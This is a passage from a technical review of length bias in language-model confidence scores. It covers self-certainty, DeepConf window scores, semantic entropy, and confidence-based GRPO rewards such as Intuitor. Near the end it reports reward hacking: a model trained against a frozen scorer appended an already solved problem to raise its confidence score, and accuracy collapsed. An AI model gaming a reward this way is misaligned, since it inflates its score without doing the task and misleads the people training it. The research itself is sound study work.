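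Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* by ending every option with a line break and including the line break's probability in the score. If the model gives the line break a probability of 0.03 after "2" and 0.98 after "20", the two options score 0.027 and 0.838. The earlier score of 0.90 for "2" was the probability of any answer that starts with 2. With the line break, "2" and "20" are mutually exclusive, and each score is the probability of one complete answer.

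An earlier version of the toolkit used the mean log-probability to compare one-digit and two-digit answers fairly. Marques and colleagues dropped it because a mean is not the probability of any event. They argue that the end marker makes length normalisation unnecessary for their arithmetic questions, where the candidates are the numbers from 2 to 36. The manual documents the method but reports no experimental results.

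The argument is convincing for numbers, which have one standard written form. It does not extend to options that can be worded in many ways, because the probability of one meaning is split among its wordings. The marker must also match how the model normally ends an answer. If the model tends to write "20." with a full stop, a line break straight after "20" will be improbable even when the model assigns "20" a high probability.

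Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 does not solve either problem. *JET* (2026) does this with summed scores without an end marker, and notes that wording and token length still affect the result. For example, if two candidates have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, rescaling changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. Listing the second candidate twice would reduce the first candidate's figure to 0.60, so the rescaled figure depends on the list as well as on the model.

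### Options of equal length and options the model can see

Test designers can avoid choosing between the sum and the mean of token log-probabilities by writing options with the same number of tokens, as *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) does with answers such as "16-bit". Both rules then rank the options identically.

Equal lengths are also worth having when the model only chooses a letter. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested models that read both images and text. The models had to pick the right description of a picture from four options in the prompt. These are the accuracies on bird pictures when the descriptions did not name the species:

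| Right option | Wrong options | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 62.8% | 54.5% |
| Short | Long | 45.2% | 54.5% |
| Long | Long | 71.2% | 65.3% |
| Long | Short | 92.8% | 80.0% |

Long descriptions contain more detail, so it makes sense that models do better when all four options are long than when all four are short. The first two rows are more informative because the right option is equally short in both. When the wrong options were longer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 17.6 points, even though the extra details that conflict with the picture should make those options easier to reject. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 57.5% on dogs but did not change on birds.

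This bias favours long options, while the raw sum favours short ones, and it has a different cause. The length of the descriptions influences which letter the model assigns the highest probability. Each letter is a single token, so dividing its log-probability by its length would change nothing.

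## Alternative measures: self-certainty, local scores and agreement between samples

Researchers can look for a score that depends less on length instead of correcting one for length. Self-certainty still averages over the whole answer, but it averages a different quantity. Other scores use only part of an answer, such as its least confident stretch or its final result. A third approach is to sample several answers and check whether they agree.

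### Self-certainty compared with entropy

Entropy and self-certainty both measure how far the model's next-token distribution p is from the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. Both can be written as a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that depends on which one comes first:

KL(p || U) = Σ p(v) ln(V × p(v)) = ln V − H

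KL(U || p) = −(1/V) × Σ ln(V × p(v))

Entropy, H, is therefore ln V minus the first divergence, and self-certainty is the second divergence averaged over the positions of an answer. The first divergence weights each token by its probability, so unlikely tokens contribute little. The second weights all tokens equally, so unlikely tokens dominate the total, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number.

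Two distributions over a vocabulary of four tokens show the difference:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 2.08 |
| 0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.136 | 4.10 |

The top token has a probability of 0.97 in both rows, and entropy barely changes. Self-certainty nearly doubles because two tokens that the model would almost never choose become 100 times less likely.

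This effect is much stronger with a real vocabulary, such as Llama 3.1's, which has about 128,000 tokens. If the model splits a probability of 0.99 evenly between two words instead of giving it all to one, entropy rises by 0.69 nats, but self-certainty hardly changes, because only two of 128,000 equally weighted terms have changed. If the top token instead falls from 0.99 to 0.5 and every other token becomes 50 times as likely, self-certainty falls by ln 50, or 3.9 nats. Self-certainty therefore mostly measures how close to zero the probabilities of most tokens are. It stays high when the model is split between two synonyms, which is useful, but also when it is split between two different answers, such as "Paris" and "London".

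### Choosing among responses by self-certainty

Kang and colleagues compared confidence measures by using each one for best-of-N selection. They sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics questions published after the model's release. For each measure, they kept the response with the highest confidence among the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. They excluded responses if a program could not extract an answer from them, and averaged the results of five runs.

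Measures based on the whole distribution, including entropy, generally beat perplexity once there were at least 16 responses. Only self-certainty kept improving up to 64 responses, while the others levelled off or got worse after 16. Kang and colleagues attribute this to response length. When they plotted each measure against the number of characters in a response, confidence rose with length for every measure except self-certainty.

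On level 4 problems from the MATH dataset, perplexity also tended to give responses that never reached an answer higher confidence than those that did, while self-certainty tended to give the responses without answers lower confidence. Many of the responses without answers were repetitive, stopped early or went on too long. Perplexity's tendency can't explain the LiveBench-Math results, which exclude such responses, but it would matter for tasks where a program can't check whether a response contains an answer.

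Self-certainty was still worse than a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer and ignores confidence. These are the accuracies with 32 responses per question on LiveBench-Math and 64 on the other tests:

| Method | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval (code reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable response | 17.66 | 82.08 | 49.09 | 42.93 |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.01 | 88.90 | 56.70 | 45.83 |
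| Majority vote | 26.25 | 90.99 | 63.40 | 50.42 |
| Borda voting, p = 1.2 | 26.69 | 90.95 | 64.10 | 50.85 |

On MATH, choosing by self-certainty gained 7.6 points over taking the first usable response, about half the gain from a majority vote. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where a majority vote doesn't work because almost every response is different. On a code-writing benchmark, self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models tested, and its results improved with more samples.

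#### Borda voting

Borda voting, the method in the last row, combines the two signals. It ranks the N responses by self-certainty, and the response at rank r then casts

(N − r + 1)^p

votes for its final answer. With p = 0 every response has one vote, as in a majority vote. As p grows, the most confident response increasingly decides the result.

Suppose six responses, ranked by self-certainty, give answer A at rank 1, B at ranks 2 and 3, and C at ranks 4, 5 and 6. Majority voting gives C, and taking the response with the highest self-certainty gives A. With p = 1, A has 6 votes, B has 5 + 4 = 9 and C has 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so B wins. With p = 0.3, C wins, and with p = 3, A wins.

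Using ranks avoids the problem that the scores themselves differ very little. In one example, a correct response had a self-certainty of 17.81 and an incorrect one 17.13, a gap of 4%. Adding up the scores for each answer is therefore almost the same as counting responses, and this method scored 63.51 on MATH with 64 samples. Averaging them scored only 32.94, because an answer that appears once with high confidence can then beat one that appears thirty times.

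Kang and colleagues found that the best p for Borda voting on MATH rose from 0.5 with 8 samples to 1.2 with 64. They chose p using results on the same test, and even at 1.2 Borda voting beat the majority vote by only 0.70 points, so most of its accuracy comes from counting answers.

### Is self-certainty free of length bias?

Kang and colleagues describe self-certainty as largely independent of response length, though the evidence for this is thin. Later work repeats the claim, including *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Intuitor training method and calls self-certainty "less prone to biases towards longer generations" than perplexity or entropy.

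Self-certainty is still an average over tokens, so adding any token with above-average self-certainty raises the score, just as adding an easy token raises the mean log-probability. Longer but meaningless reasoning can therefore raise a model's score, although Kang and colleagues conclude that it cannot. In the *U-Space* experiment described earlier, inserting a long count before a fixed answer moved self-certainty towards its value for the counting text.

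The bias could still be weaker in practice. Many tokens are hard because a few different words are plausible, which barely affects self-certainty. If hard and easy tokens have similar self-certainty, adding easy ones changes the average very little. The low scores for responses without answers also suggest that repetitive text does not always have high self-certainty. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

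The plot of confidence against length covers one model and one dataset, and it pools the responses to all the questions. A flat trend across pooled questions doesn't show that best-of-N selection is unbiased. Suppose a model gives these responses:

| Question | Characters | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 17.5 |
| Easy | 1,500 | 18.5 |
| Hard | 1,500 | 16.5 |
| Hard | 2,500 | 17.5 |

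The correlation between length and self-certainty across all four responses is zero. But the longer response to each question has the higher score, so best-of-N selection would always choose it. The correlation doesn't show this bias because confidence is lower on the hard question. A better test would compute the correlation separately for each question and average the results, as Cheng and colleagues did for mean token entropy.

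Training also provides some evidence. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with self-certainty as the only reward, it began to write much longer responses.

#### A citation that does not support the claim

Zhao and colleagues cite two papers for the claim about length bias, one of them by Kang and colleagues. The other, *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is about a different problem: whether perplexity shows how well a model uses a long input. It also came out before self-certainty existed, so it can't show that self-certainty is less biased than perplexity.

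Fang and colleagues gave models a long document and asked for a number from one of its lines. Most of the words in a typical reply, such as "the content in line … is", follow from the question alone. As document length varied, perplexity on the number correlated strongly with accuracy, while perplexity on the other words showed almost no correlation.

They then looked for such key tokens in ordinary text by measuring how much each token's log-probability rose when the model saw the full document instead of a short stretch, such as the last 64 tokens. In a collection of government reports, the rise exceeded 2 nats for fewer than 10% of tokens. Their measure, LongPPL, averages only over tokens with a large rise that are also reasonably probable given the full document. Across a set of models, LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on a long-document benchmark, whereas ordinary perplexity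 had almost no correlation with them.

This is good evidence that averaging over all tokens can hide the few that matter. The same criticism applies to self-certainty, which also averages over all tokens. LongPPL is not a general replacement for perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared reasoning strategies and found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning chains were probably too short for a correction based on distant context to help.

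### The weakest part of a response

A long reasoning trace may contain one serious mistake among thousands of routine tokens, and an average over the whole trace can hide it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore score parts of a trace. Their method, DeepConf, starts with a confidence value for each token:

C = −(1/k) × Σ ln p(v), over the k most likely tokens

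Self-certainty is the average of C over a trace. Restricting the sum in C to the top k tokens gives a different measure, which can rank distributions differently. With k = 2, the two distributions over four tokens score 2.32 and 1.77, so the first looks more confident, but self-certainty over all four tokens ranks the second as more confident.

DeepConf then averages C within a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens. It can score a trace by its lowest window, by the average of the lowest 10% of its windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens. Each option depends on length in its own way:

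- **Lowest window.** A long trace has more windows, so its worst one tends to be worse. If windows varied independently, the lowest of 4 would average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of 16 would average 1.77. This favours short traces.
- **Lowest 10% of windows.** The number of windows in the average grows with the trace. A single bad stretch can fill the lowest 10% of a short trace but only part of the lowest 10% of a long one, so dilution can return.
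- **Last 2,048 tokens.** The number of tokens is the same for every trace that is long enough, which removes dilution and makes the noise similar. But the end of a long trace follows more text, which may make it easier to predict.

#### Results with 512 traces

Fu and colleagues tested these scores on five reasoning models and five benchmarks, mostly competition mathematics. For each problem they drew 512 traces from a pool of 4,096, kept the 10% with the highest scores, and took a vote weighted by confidence. The table shows accuracy averaged over 23 combinations of model and benchmark:

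| Score used to select traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (majority vote of all 512) | 83.0% |
| First 10% of tokens | 81.9% |
| Whole trace | 83.9% |
| Lowest window of 512 tokens | 83.5% |
| Lowest window of 2,048 tokens | 84.4% |
| Lowest 10% of windows | 84.0% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |
| Last 10% of tokens | 84.6% |

The best local score beat the whole-trace average by only 0.7 points, even though the average is the score most prone to dilution. The smaller window did worse than the larger one, perhaps because the minimum of many short, noisy windows depends more on chance. Weighting the votes without discarding any traces made no difference on average.

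The averages combine large gains and large losses. On a 2025 university-run mathematics contest with 30 problems, selecting by the whole-trace average raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score from 69.6% to 84.3%, while selecting by the lowest window raised it to 79.0%. GPT-OSS-120B's score on the same contest fell from 92.9% to 80.3% with the whole-trace average and to 92.0% with the lowest window. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to cases where the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer. Keeping 90% of the traces prevented most of the losses but also eliminated most of the gains.

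Window scores are also sensitive to how the trace is divided. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) varied the window length and found that the score based on the lowest 10% depended strongly on it. Even at its best window length, that score separated correct from incorrect traces less well than NeuralConf, the paper's own score, did with the longest final segment tested.

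A program can compute the lowest window score while the model is still writing. DeepConf completes 16 traces for each problem, sets a threshold from their scores, and stops any later trace whose current window falls below it. With the stricter threshold, this used 23% to 57% fewer tokens than completing all 512 traces, and accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of what the same selection achieved on complete traces. Since a longer trace has more chances to fall below the threshold, the method probably stops more of the long ones, whether or not they are wrong.

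### The most uncertain token

The smallest possible window is a single token, which makes the score the highest token entropy in the answer. Adding easy tokens can't lower this maximum, but adding tokens can raise it. If 1% of tokens have an entropy above 2 nats, independently of each other, a 20-token answer has an 18% chance of containing one and a 200-token answer has an 87% chance. The maximum therefore favours short answers, as the sum of token entropies does.

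*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* combines the maximum with the mean. Its Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) uses a reference collection of token entropies from earlier answers. It finds the share of reference tokens with entropy at or below the new answer's mean, and the share at or below its maximum, then takes the geometric mean of the two:

CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

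Converting the maximum to a share makes it much less dependent on length. If the tokens of an answer are drawn independently from the reference distribution, the share for the maximum averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.95 for 20 tokens and 0.995 for 200. This remaining length effect tends to make long answers look more uncertain, while dilution of the mean makes them look less uncertain, so the two effects may partly cancel.

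The researchers tested CES on ten models and eight question-answering datasets, using 500 responses for each combination. These are the AUROCs for two of the models, averaged over the datasets:

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| CES | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy (several samples) | 0.637 | 0.578 |

Adding the maximum to the mean helped very little on these datasets. The researchers used the same responses to build the reference and to test the score. The method is also weak for answers of fewer than ten tokens, which have too few entropies to compare with the reference. Still, with only one generated answer, it matched or beat semantic entropy, which measures agreement between several samples.

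### The final answer alone

Scoring only the tokens of the final answer, not the reasoning, also avoids dilution. This makes scores more comparable when the answers have a fixed format, such as a number or a letter. It works poorly if the reasoning has already settled the answer. Once a model has written "so the total is 64", it will assign "64" a probability close to 1 in the answer field, even if an earlier step was wrong.

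Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, compared mean entropy over the final answer with mean entropy over the whole response, including the reasoning. They tested three reasoning models that read images and text on three benchmarks. Mean entropy over the final answer was unreliable, because its relationship with correctness changed direction between combinations of model and benchmark, and many of the effects were weak. Mean entropy over the whole response was significantly higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations, and its effect was larger than that of the final-answer measure in eight of them.

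The full response therefore contains information that the final answer lacks. But the comparison was across questions, so it supports using the full response to decide when to abstain, not to choose among several responses to one question.

### Agreement between samples

If a model gives the same answer in nine samples out of ten, it is probably more certain than if it gives five different answers. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. This share estimates the answer's total probability across all the reasoning and wordings that lead to it, so the formula doesn't include the token count. Length can still matter indirectly, because a response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer doesn't count towards any answer. This favours answers that the model can reach with short reasoning.

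#### Semantic entropy

Counting votes requires answers that a program can match exactly. Semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn and colleagues, extends the idea to free text in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if a language model judges that each one implies the other.
3. Estimate the probability P(C) of each group C and compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ P(C) ln P(C).

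In the earlier example about the capital of France, the entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats. Grouping "Paris" with "It's Paris" leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats because the uncertainty from the choice of words is removed.

The third step can bring length bias back. The simplest estimate of P(C) is the share of samples in the group, which doesn't depend on length. Other estimates use the probabilities of the sampled texts. Suppose six samples give the right answer in six different long sentences, each with a probability of 0.001, and four give the same one-word wrong answer, with a probability of 0.1. Counting samples gives the groups probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an entropy of 0.67 nats. Adding up the probabilities of the distinct texts and rescaling gives 0.06 and 0.94, and an entropy of 0.22 nats, so the model looks fairly certain of the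 wrong answer. Replacing the text probabilities with length-normalised ones can create the opposite bias.

Grouping can also depend on length. Two long answers may agree on the main point but differ in a detail, so neither fully implies the other. If all ten samples fall into separate groups, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, however well they agree on the main point. By contrast, samples of a short answer are often identical, which makes the entropy zero whether the answer is right or wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* found that semantic entropy rose with answer length in both of its models.

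Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so it can help a system decide whether to abstain but can't help it choose among the samples. To choose one, the system can take a majority vote over meanings, picking an answer from the largest group of samples that mean the same thing.

### Results by answer length

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared these measures on short answers, single sentences and long answers. The twelve models they tested read images and text and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The comparison also included P(true), the probability a model gives to "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true or false.

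The table shows AUROC averaged over the models. The cost is the number of passes per question, with one pass being an ordinary answer.

| Measure | Cost | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Highest token entropy | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Mean token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
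| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 6 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Token entropy worked well on short answers and was barely better than chance on long ones. Using the highest value instead of the mean made little difference, so averaging over many tokens can't be the only reason for the gap. A long answer may contain many claims, and the uncertainty of one token is weak evidence of whether the whole answer is right. The models wrote their answers at a temperature of 0.1, which makes nearly every token look certain. Generating a second answer at temperature 1 and measuring its entropy helped a great deal on short answers but not on long ones.

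Measures of agreement worked much better on long answers, and kernel language entropy worked best. It uses the same samples as semantic entropy but replaces strict groups with degrees of similarity, so it can still distinguish between questions when the samples fall into many groups.

The three categories differ in their questions as well as in length. Samples fell into an average of 1.4 and 2.3 groups on two multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with about 5.2 to 5.6 on the others. MM-Vet appears in a short and a long version with the same questions, and its samples averaged 5.6 groups when the answers were short and 5.5 when they were long. The small number of groups on multiple-choice questions therefore seems to come from the limited options rather than from short answers.

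Seifi and colleagues also used length to choose a measure instead of trying to remove its effect. Their system uses the highest token entropy at temperature 1 for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. It matched kernel language entropy's average AUROC of 0.74 with 2 passes instead of 11. When the system also flagged any question that the model declined to answer if given the option, its average AUROC rose to 0.79, with 3 passes. However, no measure was good enough for cautious use on long answers. With errors allowed in 20% of released answers, the best measure let a system answer 36% of the questions, compared with 70% for a perfect ranking.

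#### Checking individual claims

Long answers often mix true and false claims, so some methods score each claim separately. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) compared several of these methods on FActScore, a set of requests for biographies. One method scores a claim by the share of other sampled biographies that support it. Its average AUROC was 0.833, compared with 0.638 for the highest entropy among the claim's tokens and 0.620 for their perplexity. Scoring claims separately removes most of the variation in length, so the token scores' poor results suggest that they have problems beyond length bias.

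Agreement can also be misleading. In one example, a model got a person's profession wrong and then invented a biography to match. Other samples made the same mistake, so they supported the false claims. When Fan and colleagues asked about the profession in a separate conversation, the model gave inconsistent answers. Their method therefore turns each claim into short questions, which the model answers without seeing the biography.

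### The cost of extra samples

Measuring agreement between samples takes the most compute when answers are long. Ten samples of a 20-token answer take 200 tokens, while ten 20,000-token reasoning traces take 200,000. According to Fu and colleagues, majority voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition from 68% to 82%, but it required 511 extra traces per question, about 100 million extra tokens in total.

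Part of this work is redundant because samples often repeat each other. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) found that the share of repeated opening text in sampled code rose from about 11% to 17% as they drew more samples. Their method avoids this repetition by returning to a point where the model had another likely token and continuing from there, so every response is different. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model and eight responses per question on GSM8K, it scored 44.4%, compared with 38.7% for a majority vote of ordinary samples under the same limits on unlikely tokens.

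Confidence scores helped less in the same tests. An ordinary vote at temperature 1 scored 31.6%, self-certainty 32.2% and DeepConf 33.4%, while lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised the ordinary vote to 41.3%. But forcing the responses to differ has a drawback for measuring confidence, because their agreement no longer estimates how likely the model is to give an answer. Agreement between ordinary samples does estimate this, since they repeat each answer in proportion to its probability.

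## Confidence scores as training rewards

Using a length-biased confidence score as a training reward makes the model more likely to write answers of the length the score favours. The next round of training starts from those answers, so a small bias can build up over hundreds of updates. When the score is used to rank finished answers instead, the bias affects only which answer the system picks.

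Intuitor and similar methods reward a model only for its own confidence. This appeals to developers because reference answers are expensive to collect, and many tasks have none.

### GRPO with a confidence reward

One GRPO update has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question. Intuitor takes 128 questions at a time and samples seven answers to each.
2. A program gives every answer a reward r.
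3. The program converts the rewards for each question into advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less probable. A limit on the size of each change keeps the update small, and a penalty of strength β discourages the model from drifting far from its starting version.

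The usual verified reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Intuitor replaces it with self-certainty, the average distance of the model's predictions from a uniform distribution. Training updates the model using this reward, and the updated model then answers the next batch of questions.

Suppose a model gives four answers to one question:

| Tokens | Mean log-probability | Advantage | Summed log-probability | Advantage |
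|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.40 | −1.34 | −40 | +1.53 |
| 200 | −0.35 | −0.45 | −70 | +0.22 |
| 300 | −0.30 | +0.45 | −90 | −0.65 |
| 400 | −0.25 | +1.34 | −100 | −1.09 |

Training on the mean makes the longest answer more probable, and training on the sum makes the shortest more probable.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If the four means differed by a thousandth as much, their advantages would be the same. With verified rewards, a question whose answers are all correct or all incorrect has no effect on training, because every advantage is zero. Confidence scores almost never tie, so even when the answers are equally good, a slight bias toward longer answers can decide which ones become more probable.

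### How the reward changes average length

The effect on length is easiest to derive for an idealised update that multiplies the probability of each answer y by e^(ηr) and rescales:

p_η(y) = p(y) × e^(ηr(y)) / Z

Here η is the size of the update and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for the best possible model under a drift penalty of strength β, with η = 1/β. Zhang and colleagues derive the same form, with advantages in place of rewards, for one step of an idealised training method. A real GRPO update covers only part of the distance to that best model, so it should be compared with this form at a small η.

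Let n(y) be the length of an answer. The average length is L = Σ n(y) p_η(y). The derivative of p_η(y) with respect to η is p_η(y) × (r(y) − E[r]), so

dL/dη = Σ n(y) p_η(y) (r(y) − E[r]) = Cov(n, r)

Average length changes at a rate equal to the covariance between length and reward among answers to the same question. Differences between questions do not affect this rate. Hard questions may get answers that are both long and uncertain, but training compares those answers only with other answers to the same question.

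With advantages in place of rewards, the average length changes at a rate of ρσₙ, where ρ is the correlation between length and reward and σₙ is the standard deviation of length. In the example, σₙ is 112 tokens, and ρ is +1 for the mean and −0.98 for the sum. An update with η = 0.1 would change the average length from 250 tokens to about 261 with the mean, or 239 with the sum.

If every token has a surprisal of c nats, the summed log-probability of an n-token answer is −cn, and its covariance with length is −c × Var(n), which is always negative. For averaged scores, the sign of the covariance has to be measured. Cheng, Tian and Xu found that among answers to the same prompt, longer ones usually had lower mean token entropy in base models and higher in instruction-trained models. A reward for low mean entropy should therefore lengthen the answers of most base models at first and shorten those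 of most instruction-trained models.

The derivation covers only one small update. After that update, the model generates different answers and, if it is also the scorer, assigns different scores, so the covariance can shrink or change sign. Raising the probability of one answer also changes the probability of others, because the same weights produce all of them.

#### GRPO's own division by length

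GRPO can affect answer length even when the reward has no length bias. The usual formula divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. With an advantage of +1, each token is therefore weighted by 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.0025 in a 400-token answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues described how this favours shorter answers among those rewarded and longer answers among those penalised.

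In the idealised update, this division replaces A with A/n, so average length changes at the rate Cov(n, A/n). If the advantage is unrelated to length, this rate is zero. For example, if two 100-token answers have advantages of +1 and −1, and two 400-token answers have the same advantages, the good answer of each length gains as much probability as the bad one loses. The average length stays the same at first, but good answers become shorter on average and bad ones longer.

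Intuitor's formula includes this division. The division can't explain why two rewards change response length in opposite directions when the rest of the training method is the same.

### The Intuitor ablations

Zhao and colleagues trained base versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They ran 58 updates, about one pass through the data, and limited answers to 3,072 tokens.

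Rewarding self-certainty raised the larger model's accuracy on MATH500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for verified rewards. On LiveCodeBench, a test of code writing, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with self-certainty but fell to 8.5% with verified rewards. The larger model's answers became longer under both rewards, and the increase was considerably greater under self-certainty.

They then replaced self-certainty with other confidence scores:

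| Reward | Model | Length | Accuracy or stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 3B | Fell sharply | Accuracy fell sharply |
| Mean log-probability | 1.5B | Rose | Training became unstable |
| Low mean token entropy | 1.5B | Endless repetition | Model wrote one character over and over |
| Low mean token entropy | 3B | Rose | Accuracy peaked, then declined steadily |
| Self-certainty | 1.5B | Fell | Accuracy improved |
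| Self-certainty | 3B | Rose | Accuracy improved |

(The printed formula for the entropy reward has the wrong sign and would reward high entropy, but the results fit a reward for low entropy.)

The sum and the mean had the effects expected from the covariance, but the models were different, so the comparison is not clean. Before training, the 1.5B model often wrote repetitive text, and repetition lowers entropy, so both averaged rewards could reinforce it from the start. Self-certainty did not reinforce repetition in the same model, and answers became shorter because they contained less gibberish. This is probably the best evidence that self-certainty is more resistant to repetition.

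Part of self-certainty's success as a training reward may have come from the prompt for the 3B model, which told it to stop immediately after giving its final answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the problem and then go on to an unrelated one, and training on self-certainty made this more common. Zhao and colleagues got stable training with the 7B and 14B models only after they simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more answers per question.

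#### A frozen scorer

Intuitor computes self-certainty with the current version of the model, so the scorer changes during training. Zhao and colleagues also tried using the original base model as a frozen scorer, with a smaller batch of 224 answers per update.

Around update 100, the model began to add a second, already solved problem after its answer. Average length rose steeply and validation accuracy collapsed. The added text was presumably easy for the scorer to predict, so it raised the average confidence score without improving the answer.

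Training remained stable under the same conditions when the scorer was updated. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. The experiment supports this conclusion for one model over the length of the run, but later studies found that self-certainty can also fail with an updated scorer.

### Programming problems and shorter answers

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect on length. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 6,753 programming problems. Each update used 64 problems with 16 answers each, a limit of 8,192 tokens and no drift penalty. They tested four rewards, each averaged over the answer: self-certainty, low token entropy, log-probability, and the probability gap between the two most likely tokens.

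All four confidence rewards cut the average answer from about 7,300 tokens at update 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at update 100. Verified rewards also shortened answers, but only to about 5,300 tokens.

The models became more confident without becoming more accurate. By update 100, the average negative log-probability per token had fallen from 1.05 nats to between 0.10 and 0.21 under the confidence rewards, compared with 0.92 under verified rewards. Words associated with reasoning became less than half as common, and a measure of repetition rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030.

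Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose at first and then fell. The lengths in this table are from the last update listed:

| Reward | Peak accuracy (update) | Later accuracy (update) | Later length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (about 50) | 9.3% (200) | 607 tokens |
| Low mean token entropy | 16.6% (about 30) | 13.9% (160) | about 8,100 |
| Mean log-probability | 15.1% (about 50) | 13.9% (170) | about 8,000 |
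| Gap between top two tokens | 15.0% (about 40) | 13.3% (150) | about 8,180 |
| Verified | not given | 15.4% (100) | about 5,300 |

The later answer lengths complicate the conclusion that confidence rewards shorten answers. Three of the four rewards ended with answers close to the token limit and almost no uncertainty per token. If these are the same runs, answers stopped getting shorter and started getting longer some time after update 100. Very short answers and long, highly predictable ones can both have low average uncertainty per token, so training can move from one to the other. Accuracy stayed near 14%, so the models were probably still writing a solution before filling the remaining space.

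Jin and colleagues attribute the difference between short and long collapses to the number of answers per question, because runs with 8 or 12 answers ended in short collapses. But the self-certainty runs with 8 and 12 answers lasted only 80 and 70 updates, respectively. If the runs with the other rewards were similarly brief, they may have stopped before the reversal.

### Early gains and later decline

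Other studies find the same rise and fall in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on MATH with rewards based on self-certainty, mean log-probability and mean token entropy. For most models, accuracy improved for about 20 updates and then declined. With self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% at update 20, then fell to 45.4% at update 80. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, which had extensive mathematical training and rose from 53.2% to 67.0% over the same period.

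The early gain for Qwen2.5-3B came from formatting. Here is how the automatic marker classified 496 of its answers:

| Update | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261. The model produced no more right answers at update 20 than at the start, and only put more of them in the required box.

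Shorter answers helped the model finish within the token limit. In two of the paper's examples, Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer after nearly 3,000 tokens, then kept checking it until it hit the limit. A reward that discourages this can raise measured accuracy without improving the reasoning. The same may be true of the early gains on programming problems, where answers averaged 7,300 tokens under a limit of 8,192.

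Further training removes checks that the model needs. Over 80 training updates on self-certainty, words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" fell from 5.4% to 3.4% of the text in Qwen3-1.7B's answers. Such words often have high entropy, so a confidence reward discourages them whether or not the doubt is justified.

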